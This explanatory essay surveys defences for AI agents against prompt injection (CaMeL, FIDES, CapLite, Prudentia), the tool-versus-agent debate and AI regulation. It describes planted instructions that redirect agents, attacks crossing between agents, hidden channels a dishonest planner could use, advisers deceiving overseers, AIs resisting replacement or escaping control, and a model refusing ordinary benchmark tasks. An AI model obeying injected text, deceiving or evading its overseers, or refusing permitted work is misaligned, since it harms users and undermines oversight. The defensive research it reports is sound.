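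Suppose the notes contain an outsider's hidden instruction to delete the user's files. It may fool the second model, but that model can't delete anything, and the program has no step that deletes files. The outsider might instead get the second model to return the wrong address. The program would then try to send the report there, but the policy would stop it because the outsider has no permission to read the report.

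Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a similar system from Microsoft, called FIDES. It attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for who may read it and one for whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both can read the result:

readers(summary) = readers(report) ∩ readers(salary list).

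If Anna and Ben may read the report but only Anna may read the salary list, the agent can send a summary of both documents to Anna but not to Ben. Similarly, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted.

### Tasks completed with and without CaMeL

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Researchers run the tasks normally and then with instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test for teams of agents, in which one agent passes work to specialists. The change barely affected the difficulty for agents without CaMeL. The table shows the results with each agent behind CaMeL.

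| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 84% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 13% | 2.1% | 0% |

The completion figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks, because it refused the other 52 even when nobody had tampered with them. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it refused because it detected a security test. *AutoDojo* (2026), a separate benchmark, also reports that attacks on CaMeL rarely succeeded when it ran on five other models.

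The two strongest models lost the least, probably because they are better at writing a complete program in advance. But more capable models don't always lose less. On a second benchmark, which covers industrial equipment maintenance, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by 5 points and Fable 5's by 21. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the full design would probably block some more tasks.

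GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. This doesn't show that good training is enough, because 949 tests can't rule out rare failures and real attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the boundary between two agents. One agent copied text from a web page into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a request from its user. The team as a whole had no guarantee, even though each agent kept its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any such team has this weakness if even one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, sending instructions and data through separate channels, stopped every attack but lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate from 73 to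 66 percent.

### The extra computation, and who writes the rules

CaMeL also needs more computation. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo using 15 openly available models, all but two of which had 12 billion weights or fewer. The table gives averages.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
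| Progent | 44% | 4.9% | 63,000 |
| IPIGuard | 40% | 3.1% | 61,000 |
| DRIFT | 36% | 1.5% | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 25% | 0.1% | 94,000 |
| CapLite | 28% | 0% | 17,000 |

CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Much of this came from programs that didn't work, which the model could try to repair up to ten times. With one model, 68 percent of attempts never produced a program that ran. A model that writes better code should waste fewer tokens, so these figures probably overstate the extra token use for leading models.

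The other defences differ mainly in what the agent's own model has to write. With Progent it writes the list of permissions, with IPIGuard a graph of the planned actions, and with DRIFT a plan and a checklist for the details. A mistake in one of these could let an attack through, whereas a mistake in a CaMeL program usually just made the task fail. Larger models didn't solve the problem. In two model families, they were easier to hijack than the smaller ones, and the permissions they wrote for Progent did not make up for it.

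Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, doesn't let the model write any of the rules. Ordinary code uses each tool's description to determine whether the tool only reads data or changes something. The model must list every change it intends to make before it reads any outside material. A change then goes ahead only if the user's request contains the exact recipient, amount or destination. None of the 13,935 attacks on CapLite succeeded.

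This rule is strict enough that CapLite would interrupt the request about Anna to ask the user to confirm her address, which is only in the notes. Such questions counted as failures in the experiment and made up around a tenth of CapLite's failures. More often, CapLite failed because the small models left a necessary step out of their plans.

### When the agent has to read before it can plan

An agent can plan the email to Anna without seeing the notes, but it can't plan "Do everything on my to-do list" without reading the list, because the list determines which tools it needs. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this problem. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow a path that its program already contains.

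In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require an agent to change its plan along the way. Their own 60 tasks all require the agent to replan and to follow some outside instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. These tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Li and colleagues tested nine defences with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and judged none ready for real use. CaMeL and DRIFT completed far fewer tasks because they depended on their first plan. A better planner could prepare for a login page, but none could prepare for everything a to-do list might contain.

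FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can choose to read text that the system hides from it by default. Once it does, the system treats everything the planner writes as untrusted and refuses actions with serious consequences. The planner can avoid this by asking the second model a narrow question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. The answer is yes or no, so instructions planted in the email can influence the planner by at most one bit. Low-bandwidth oracles rely on the same principle.

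Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though without restricting answers in this way. Averaged over the four kinds of task, an ordinary agent completed 84 percent, while FIDES completed 61 percent with its policy checks off and 50 percent with them on. About two-thirds of the loss therefore came from GPT-4o's difficulty working with text it couldn't see, rather than from the policy checks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled hidden text better and raised completion on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

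Better models won't recover all of the loss, because some of the blocked tasks require what the policy is meant to prevent. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES treats the file as untrusted and blocks any payment based on it, because it can't distinguish a real bill from a planted one.

A narrower agent may lose much less. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns that developers can choose from to suit the job. A customer service agent might only pick from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never see the results. An agent that collects invoices could have a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could then, at worst, end up in the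 collection, which its author could also achieve by sending a real invoice.

### Counting the approvals

These comparisons make ordinary agents look more independent than they are, because developers often require a person to approve any action with serious consequences, partly to guard against prompt injection. Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, therefore count how many AgentDojo tasks an agent can complete without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24 percent of tasks unaided, while FIDES completed 50 percent. Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planning model is given the policies so that it can try to avoid breaking them, completed 59 percent.

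By this measure the built-in limits made the agent more useful, because the system could show that many actions were safe to carry out without asking. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch once for an email that lists ten jobs, instead of asking for approval ten times. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals over all the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, and it completed almost as many tasks. But a user who vouches for the email without reading it carefully has approved all ten jobs.

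In tests with hidden instructions on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia stopped every attack and asked for no approvals. It completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent with every model tested. With o4-mini on Reddit, it completed 64 percent of tasks, while the ordinary agent, often distracted by the hidden instructions, completed 36 percent. However, the tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never needed to read the hidden text.

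### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL and FIDES prevent untrusted text from causing an action or a flow of data that the policy forbids, provided that the labels are right and the software enforcing them works. Costa and colleagues prove a precise version of this guarantee for confidential data, called explicit secrecy. If the agent performs the same sequence of actions on two copies of a company's files that differ only in their secrets, everything outsiders can see must be the same in both cases.

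The agent's choice of actions can still reveal secret information. If it emails the lawyers only when a secret file mentions a merger, anyone who sees the email go out can guess that a merger is coming. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read a secret. Other researchers found a related flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can keep labelling a value as trusted even though untrusted text determined it.

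Untrusted text can also change the content of an action that the policy allows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry can rewrite the message, though it can't change the recipient.

None of this protects against a bad plan that the model makes from the user's own request. Syed and colleagues mention an agent that deletes files still in use because their names contain the word "old". In one of the AgentDojo banking tasks, the user asked for a new password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES changed the password because of a large payment, without reading what the payment was for. The policy allowed this because the amount came from a trusted source. The system also treats text that a user pastes into a request as trusted, even if it contains hidden instructions that the user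 hasn't noticed.

A planner with unwanted goals would be more dangerous, and these designs assume that the planner has none. Kolluri and colleagues use a policy that lets an agent send data to anyone as long as no untrusted text has influenced its decision, on the assumption that the user must then have wanted the data sent. The same policy would let a planner leak a document in pursuit of its own unwanted goals.

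As with a proof, the guarantee is only as good as the rules people write (Besanson, 2026, *SARC*). Even the count of successful attacks depends on the policy. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on, and Costa and colleagues lowered the count to zero after inspecting those attacks. The cases they excluded in their experiments included messages that the policy permitted and attacks that changed only the wording of a text.

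When a policy check fails, a person is often the last safeguard. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would reject any harmful action caused by a hidden instruction, but they warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users who see too many requests start approving them without thinking. Fewer requests should help, though these experiments did not measure how carefully real users read them.

### Would the limits hold for a much more capable model?

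There is a good argument that built-in limits would still hold for more capable agents. The second model in CaMeL can't send an email, however intelligent it is, because nothing connects it to the email tool. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) argues that limits enforced outside the model hold even if the planner is completely untrustworthy. Greater ability may also reduce the drawbacks of these limits, as it did for GPT-5.5 compared with GPT-4.1.

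A more capable model could, however, do more with whatever the permissions allow. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that classical methods for finding and narrowing hidden channels may not be enough for agents that act strategically. Two such agents might communicate through the order of their actions, which explicit secrecy does not cover. A capable model might also find mistakes in the interpreter, although engineers could reduce this risk by verifying the interpreter as they did the seL4 kernel. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, because people expect these agents to handle any task.

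Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different permissions. A rule that blocks the agent from the payroll database should hold even for a very capable model, if the software is sound and nobody gives the agent another way in. But a rule that lets the agent send any email that seems to serve the user's request restricts such a model very little, since it could do a great deal of harm with persuasive emails alone.

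The designs also guard against different threats. CaMeL and FIDES protect an honest planner from deceptive text, so they would be a poor defence against a capable planner with goals of its own. CapLite comes closer to defending against such a planner, because its code compares every recipient and amount with the user's request, whichever model proposed them. A dishonest planner could still write Anna a misleading message, but it couldn't send the report to a stranger unless the user confirmed the address. With the mostly small models that Xu and colleagues tested, this level of protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59 percent to 28 percent.

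## Can limited systems do the work of general agents, and will people choose them?

A company needs a strong reason to choose an agent that completes only about half as many tasks as another. Some researchers have argued that companies need never face this choice, because software without long-term goals could do everything people want from an agent, so hardly anyone would need to build an agent.

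### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky made an early version of this argument in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review he wrote while helping run the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute, which later became MIRI, wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if 100 leading experts had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. He thought building a tool would be safer.

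His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. The scores don't depend on whether the driver accepts the route, so nothing in the program's design favors tricking anyone.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and some alternatives. In nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

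Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. When the chess computer Deep Blue chose a move, the full explanation was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people might not be able to check that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. Designers who wanted understandable plans would need some way to score understanding. But a program that scores explanations by their effect on the user is searching for ways to influence the user. If the score were the user's happiness, the program might do best by persuading people to take drugs.

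Yudkowsky also denied that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without a person approving each action. People tend to think of programs that need approval because those are the ones they see.

Google Maps is safe partly because drivers can judge a route for themselves and lose little if it is bad. Neither is true of a plan to cure cancer. Still, Yudkowsky's examples don't show that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent, since a person who reads a bad plan has a chance to reject it.

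### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, extended the idea from one program to a large collection of them. He called the model Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. No single service has to be able to do everything, because the collection includes services that develop new ones.

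On this model, the development of a drug for high blood pressure might go as follows:

1. A conversational service asks doctors and patients what they need, and another turns their answers into a technical specification.
2. Several competing services propose molecules.
3. Other services simulate the molecules, score them against the specification and look for signs of toxicity.
4. A planning service suggests laboratory experiments and estimates their cost. People approve a budget, and robots carry out the work.
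5. Rival services search the results for errors and for risks that regulators or patients would object to.
6. People decide whether to start a clinical trial.

Each service stops when it has delivered its result. The people who run the project hold the long-term goal of a safe medicine, and no program has to pursue it from beginning to end. People could develop software in a similar way. One service would write a specification, others would write and test separate functions, another would look for security holes, and a person would decide what to release.

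Drexler chose medical research as a case study because a MIRI paper had used it as a warning. In that paper, a superintelligent agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that cancer research consists of many tasks that need different skills, and that the law already requires human oversight of the dangerous ones. He added that developers would select AI services that do their jobs quickly and cheaply. A service that gathered extra computers or resisted replacement would waste effort, so selection should work against such behaviour.

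Drexler restated the model in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published around January 2026. Competing systems generate plans, people choose among the plans with help from AI critics, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and other systems review the results. He argues that this arrangement can be trustworthy even if some of its components are not, because collusion between systems with opposing roles would be difficult.

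That argument is weaker if one language model fills all the roles, because a flaw in the planner may then also be a flaw in the critic. Teams can also have weaknesses that their members lack, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found with CaMeL. Drexler acknowledges in his 2019 report that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents.

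### A loop that turns a predictor into an agent

A few lines of ordinary code are enough to cross that line. Suppose a predictor can estimate how likely any event is, and a programmer wants a newsletter to have 1,000 new subscribers by the end of the month. The programmer writes a scaffold that does the following:

1. Record the goal and everything known about the newsletter so far.
2. List a thousand possible next actions.
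3. For each one, ask the predictor: "If we do this, how likely are we to reach the goal?"
4. Select the action with the highest probability.
5. Carry it out, add the result to the record and return to step 2.

If step 5 were "show the action to the user and stop", the program would be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. His sketch of such a program ended with the command "report". Step 5 as written makes the program an agent. The predictor is the same in both versions and still has no goals, since the goal is a line of text in the scaffold.

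The agent can also do harm even when the predictor's estimates are correct. The predictor might give a 12 percent chance of success to writing better articles, 15 percent to buying advertisements and 60 percent to signing up strangers without their consent. The scaffold would then sign up the strangers, because that option is the most likely to succeed.

A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that has to find the best plan using the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better at the work than anyone on the staff, so the best plan could be to let it run the project.

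### Why tools tend to become agents

People have good reasons to write that loop. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that acting improves both an AI's results and its ability to learn.

The argument about results is partly about speed. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, making everything else faster can speed up the job by a factor of at most 1/*h*. Gwern Branwen's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay. However fast the program becomes, the whole process can be at most twice as fast. As AI improves, the overseer accounts for a growing share of the remaining time.

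The human overseer may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of chess programs, grandmasters in the 1990s chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007.

Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it can choose its own data. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some threshold among 1,000 dose levels, and each test shows whether one dose is toxic. A system that chooses each dose based on earlier results can halve the remaining range each time, so it finds the threshold in about ten tests. A system given results for ten random doses will typically still have about 170 possible thresholds. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering, so the best agent should never do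 worse than the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Language models are a partial counterexample to the argument about learning, because they acquired most of their knowledge by predicting existing text, without choosing it or acting on anything. Karnofsky had also anticipated the point about data, noting that a tool can report which data would be useful and why, and people can then collect them. In the drug example, a scientist could run the ten tests the tool suggests and find the threshold just as reliably. The main disadvantage is the time the scientist takes to read and act on each suggestion, so the argument about learning is largely another argument about speed.

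### Drexler's and Bengio's answers

Drexler accepts that AI will take over decisions that must be made quickly, such as when to fire a defensive missile. He expects people to keep control of strategy, where speed matters less and mistakes are more serious. US nuclear strategy took decades to develop, yet it allows for an almost immediate counterstrike. A system that could make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest excellent options. If people chose among them only a few times a year, *h* would be tiny and they would lose little speed.

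An adviser might still manipulate the people who choose. Drexler proposes scoring advice on what would happen if people followed it. Suppose a plan would earn $10 million, and managers have a 50 percent chance of adopting it after an honest description and a 90 percent chance after a misleading one. If the adviser is scored on actual earnings, its expected score is $5 million for the honest description and $9 million for the misleading one. If it is scored on what the plan would earn once adopted, its score is $10 million either way, so it gains nothing by deceiving the managers. Drexler warns, however, that competition may undo this, because services that tell customers what they want to hear will win if customers prefer them.

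His report says someone will likely build general agents "unless actively prevented", and it doesn't claim that services would stop them. But it argues that by then people could already have very capable services to advise and protect them, so they would have less to gain from an agent.

Bengio's plan no longer depends on people choosing to do without agents. In April 2026 he told Wiblin that he could have explained Scientist AI better, because he had emphasized its lack of agency so much. The agent he now plans would run the same loop with a safety goal added to step 3. If that goal covered consent, signing up strangers would score badly.

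Bengio thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than current models because its training concentrates on what is true. Wiblin doubted this, since the large companies would presumably have invested in a method that made their models better. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were focused on small improvements to current methods because they were afraid of falling behind. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that Scientist AI would be more capable. His agent would also have to cope with searches that find the predictor's rare mistakes.

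### What people have built

Karnofsky's prediction looked right for about a decade. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it answered questions and left any action to the user. Developers then gave such models web browsers, programming tools and permission to use them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies make AI more agentic because it is good business and their users want it.

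Sign-ups in 2026 suggest that many people want general agents. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the company opened them on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent within a month and a half.

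Agents can also work for much longer without help. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, mostly software tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. If an agent needs one hour for a 27-hour task but stops 60 times for a two-minute approval, the job takes three hours, and many users will be tempted to switch the approvals off.

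Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating an action from taking it. But that separation also made it easy to turn tools into agents, because developers could add a scaffold that let an existing model act.

The record on Drexler's model is mixed. In *Import AI 441*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent. Drexler says that most "agentic" products organise work on particular tasks. METR's results are consistent with this, since even a 27-hour programming task has a definite end.

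In 2019 Drexler expected broad abilities to come from combining many specialised components, but a single language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions. A personal agent with standing access to someone's email and bank card also has no obvious end to its work. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) took Drexler's model to imply that human researchers would still have to put new AI systems together, and that automating every step "wouldn’t be anybody’s first choice". But by April 2026, according to Wiblin, the leading companies were trying to get current models to design their successors as soon as possible.

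The best evidence for narrow systems comes from science. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It doesn't make plans or take actions. GenCast, a weather model from the same company, was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 97 percent of 1,320 measures (Price and colleagues, *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, 2024). These results show that a system can lead its field without being an agent, but they don't show that a general agent would do worse, because the comparisons were with other specialised methods.

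Specialised systems don't always keep their lead over general ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later one of its general language models reached gold. Narrow systems probably keep their lead longest where the data are unusual and the question is always the same, as with predicting protein shapes. Even there, a general agent can use AlphaFold to predict a structure, so narrow systems may make agents more useful rather than replace them.

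### Who would pay for a safer, weaker system?

A buyer has reason to accept a weaker system if the harm it avoids costs the buyer more than the lost performance:

value lost < reduction in the chance of an accident × the part of the damage that the buyer pays for.

Suppose a general agent earns a company $1 million a year and a limited one earns $700,000. The limited agent lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which prevents an average of $900,000 in damage a year. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it should choose the limited agent. But if it would go bankrupt after paying $50 million, the other $950 million would fall on people who have no say in the choice. The lower risk is then worth only $45,000 a year to the company, so it will choose the general agent.

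This suggests safe designs will sell first where an accident mainly hurts the buyer, or where buyers already insist on guarantees, as grid operators do. A limit can also make up for its drawbacks if it replaces human approvals, as Prudentia's did on office tasks. But for the most serious risks, such as an agent escaping human control, almost all the damage would fall on people other than the buyer.

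Philanthropy and governments might pay instead, but the sums are small. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by April 2026, according to the summary of Wiblin's interview. It hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, but a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Its backers include the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Bengio had said a year earlier that companies were investing heavily in agents because they could make a "fast buck" there.

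Critics also object that Scientist AI will arrive too late. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continues, a guardrail that arrives a year late will have to judge agents that can handle tasks ten times as long. The Safeguarded AI programme changed course partly because AI advanced faster than its founders expected. Bengio told Goldman that he was increasingly confident of success in "a reasonable number of years". He told Wiblin that with so much at stake it would be irrational not to try, even without a guarantee of success. The stakes are a good reason to fund the research, but they don't answer the objection about timing.

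Be Giant says the predictor's first job is to act as a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini. Selling it this way avoids some of these difficulties, because customers would keep the agent they already use and pay only for the extra checks. Bengio points out that companies already use monitors, so this one could replace a monitor that nobody has good reason to trust. The guardrail would still need to assess the agent's plans. One much less capable than the agent would have to either approve plans whose dangers it couldn't detect or block a lot of useful work.

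The large companies also seem more willing to add safe designs to their models than to replace the models. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind relies mainly on training to give models good values, and on monitoring and access control in case the training fails. It treats safer design patterns as one of several ways to make those defences more effective. Adding to existing models is cheaper for a company that has already spent heavily on training them, but it leaves much of the safety case dependent on what the model learned in training.

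Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might bet on Scientist AI to try to overtake the others. Bengio called this plausible, but neither named such a company.

### Could the law change the choice?

Karnofsky predicted in 2012 that some people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He didn't expect them to use anyone's theory of safe goals, because it would slow them down, and concluded that security measures would have to stop them.

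Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more specific rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would restrict systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would be more lenient with systems that lack at least one, such as AlphaFold, which is highly capable but narrow, or a self-driving car, which is autonomous but only drives. Developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, which means they would pay for the harm a system causes even if they were not careless. Aguirre would also cap the computing power used to train or run a model.

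Strict liability gives buyers a direct reason to choose safer designs, because a company that chooses a riskier one has to pay for more of the resulting damage. This doesn't help if the company can't pay, so a law would also have to require insurance or large reserves. Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to police, because a user can add it to a general and intelligent model by using the five-step loop. A regulator that approved the model as a tool would also have to monitor what people built around it. The cap on computing power avoids this problem because it applies to the model itself, but it would also restrict harmless systems that need a lot of computation.

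Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring evidence of safety in advance, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but like the other two, it would let the government block dangerous models.

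Whether such a law would favour safe designs depends on the evidence the regulator accepts. If good test results are enough, companies can keep submitting ordinary trained models, even though ten thousand successful tests can't rule out rare disasters. If a developer has to show that the chance of a serious accident is below a stated limit, a system with enforced permissions or a checked proof would have an advantage. But the regulator could set such a standard only if some useful system could meet it. Otherwise the rule would amount to a ban, and companies would lobby against it on those grounds.

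A national law would also leave developers in other countries free to sell unrestricted agents. Bengio therefore wants a treaty, perhaps beginning with a group of democracies. Its members would agree to develop advanced AI only by methods with strong safety assurances, not to use it to dominate other countries, and to share the benefits. He now thinks people using AI to seize power may be a more likely catastrophe than AI escaping control, partly because he believes Scientist AI offers a way to prevent AI from escaping control. An honest predictor that worked as intended would not prevent people from seizing power, and could make it easier for them.
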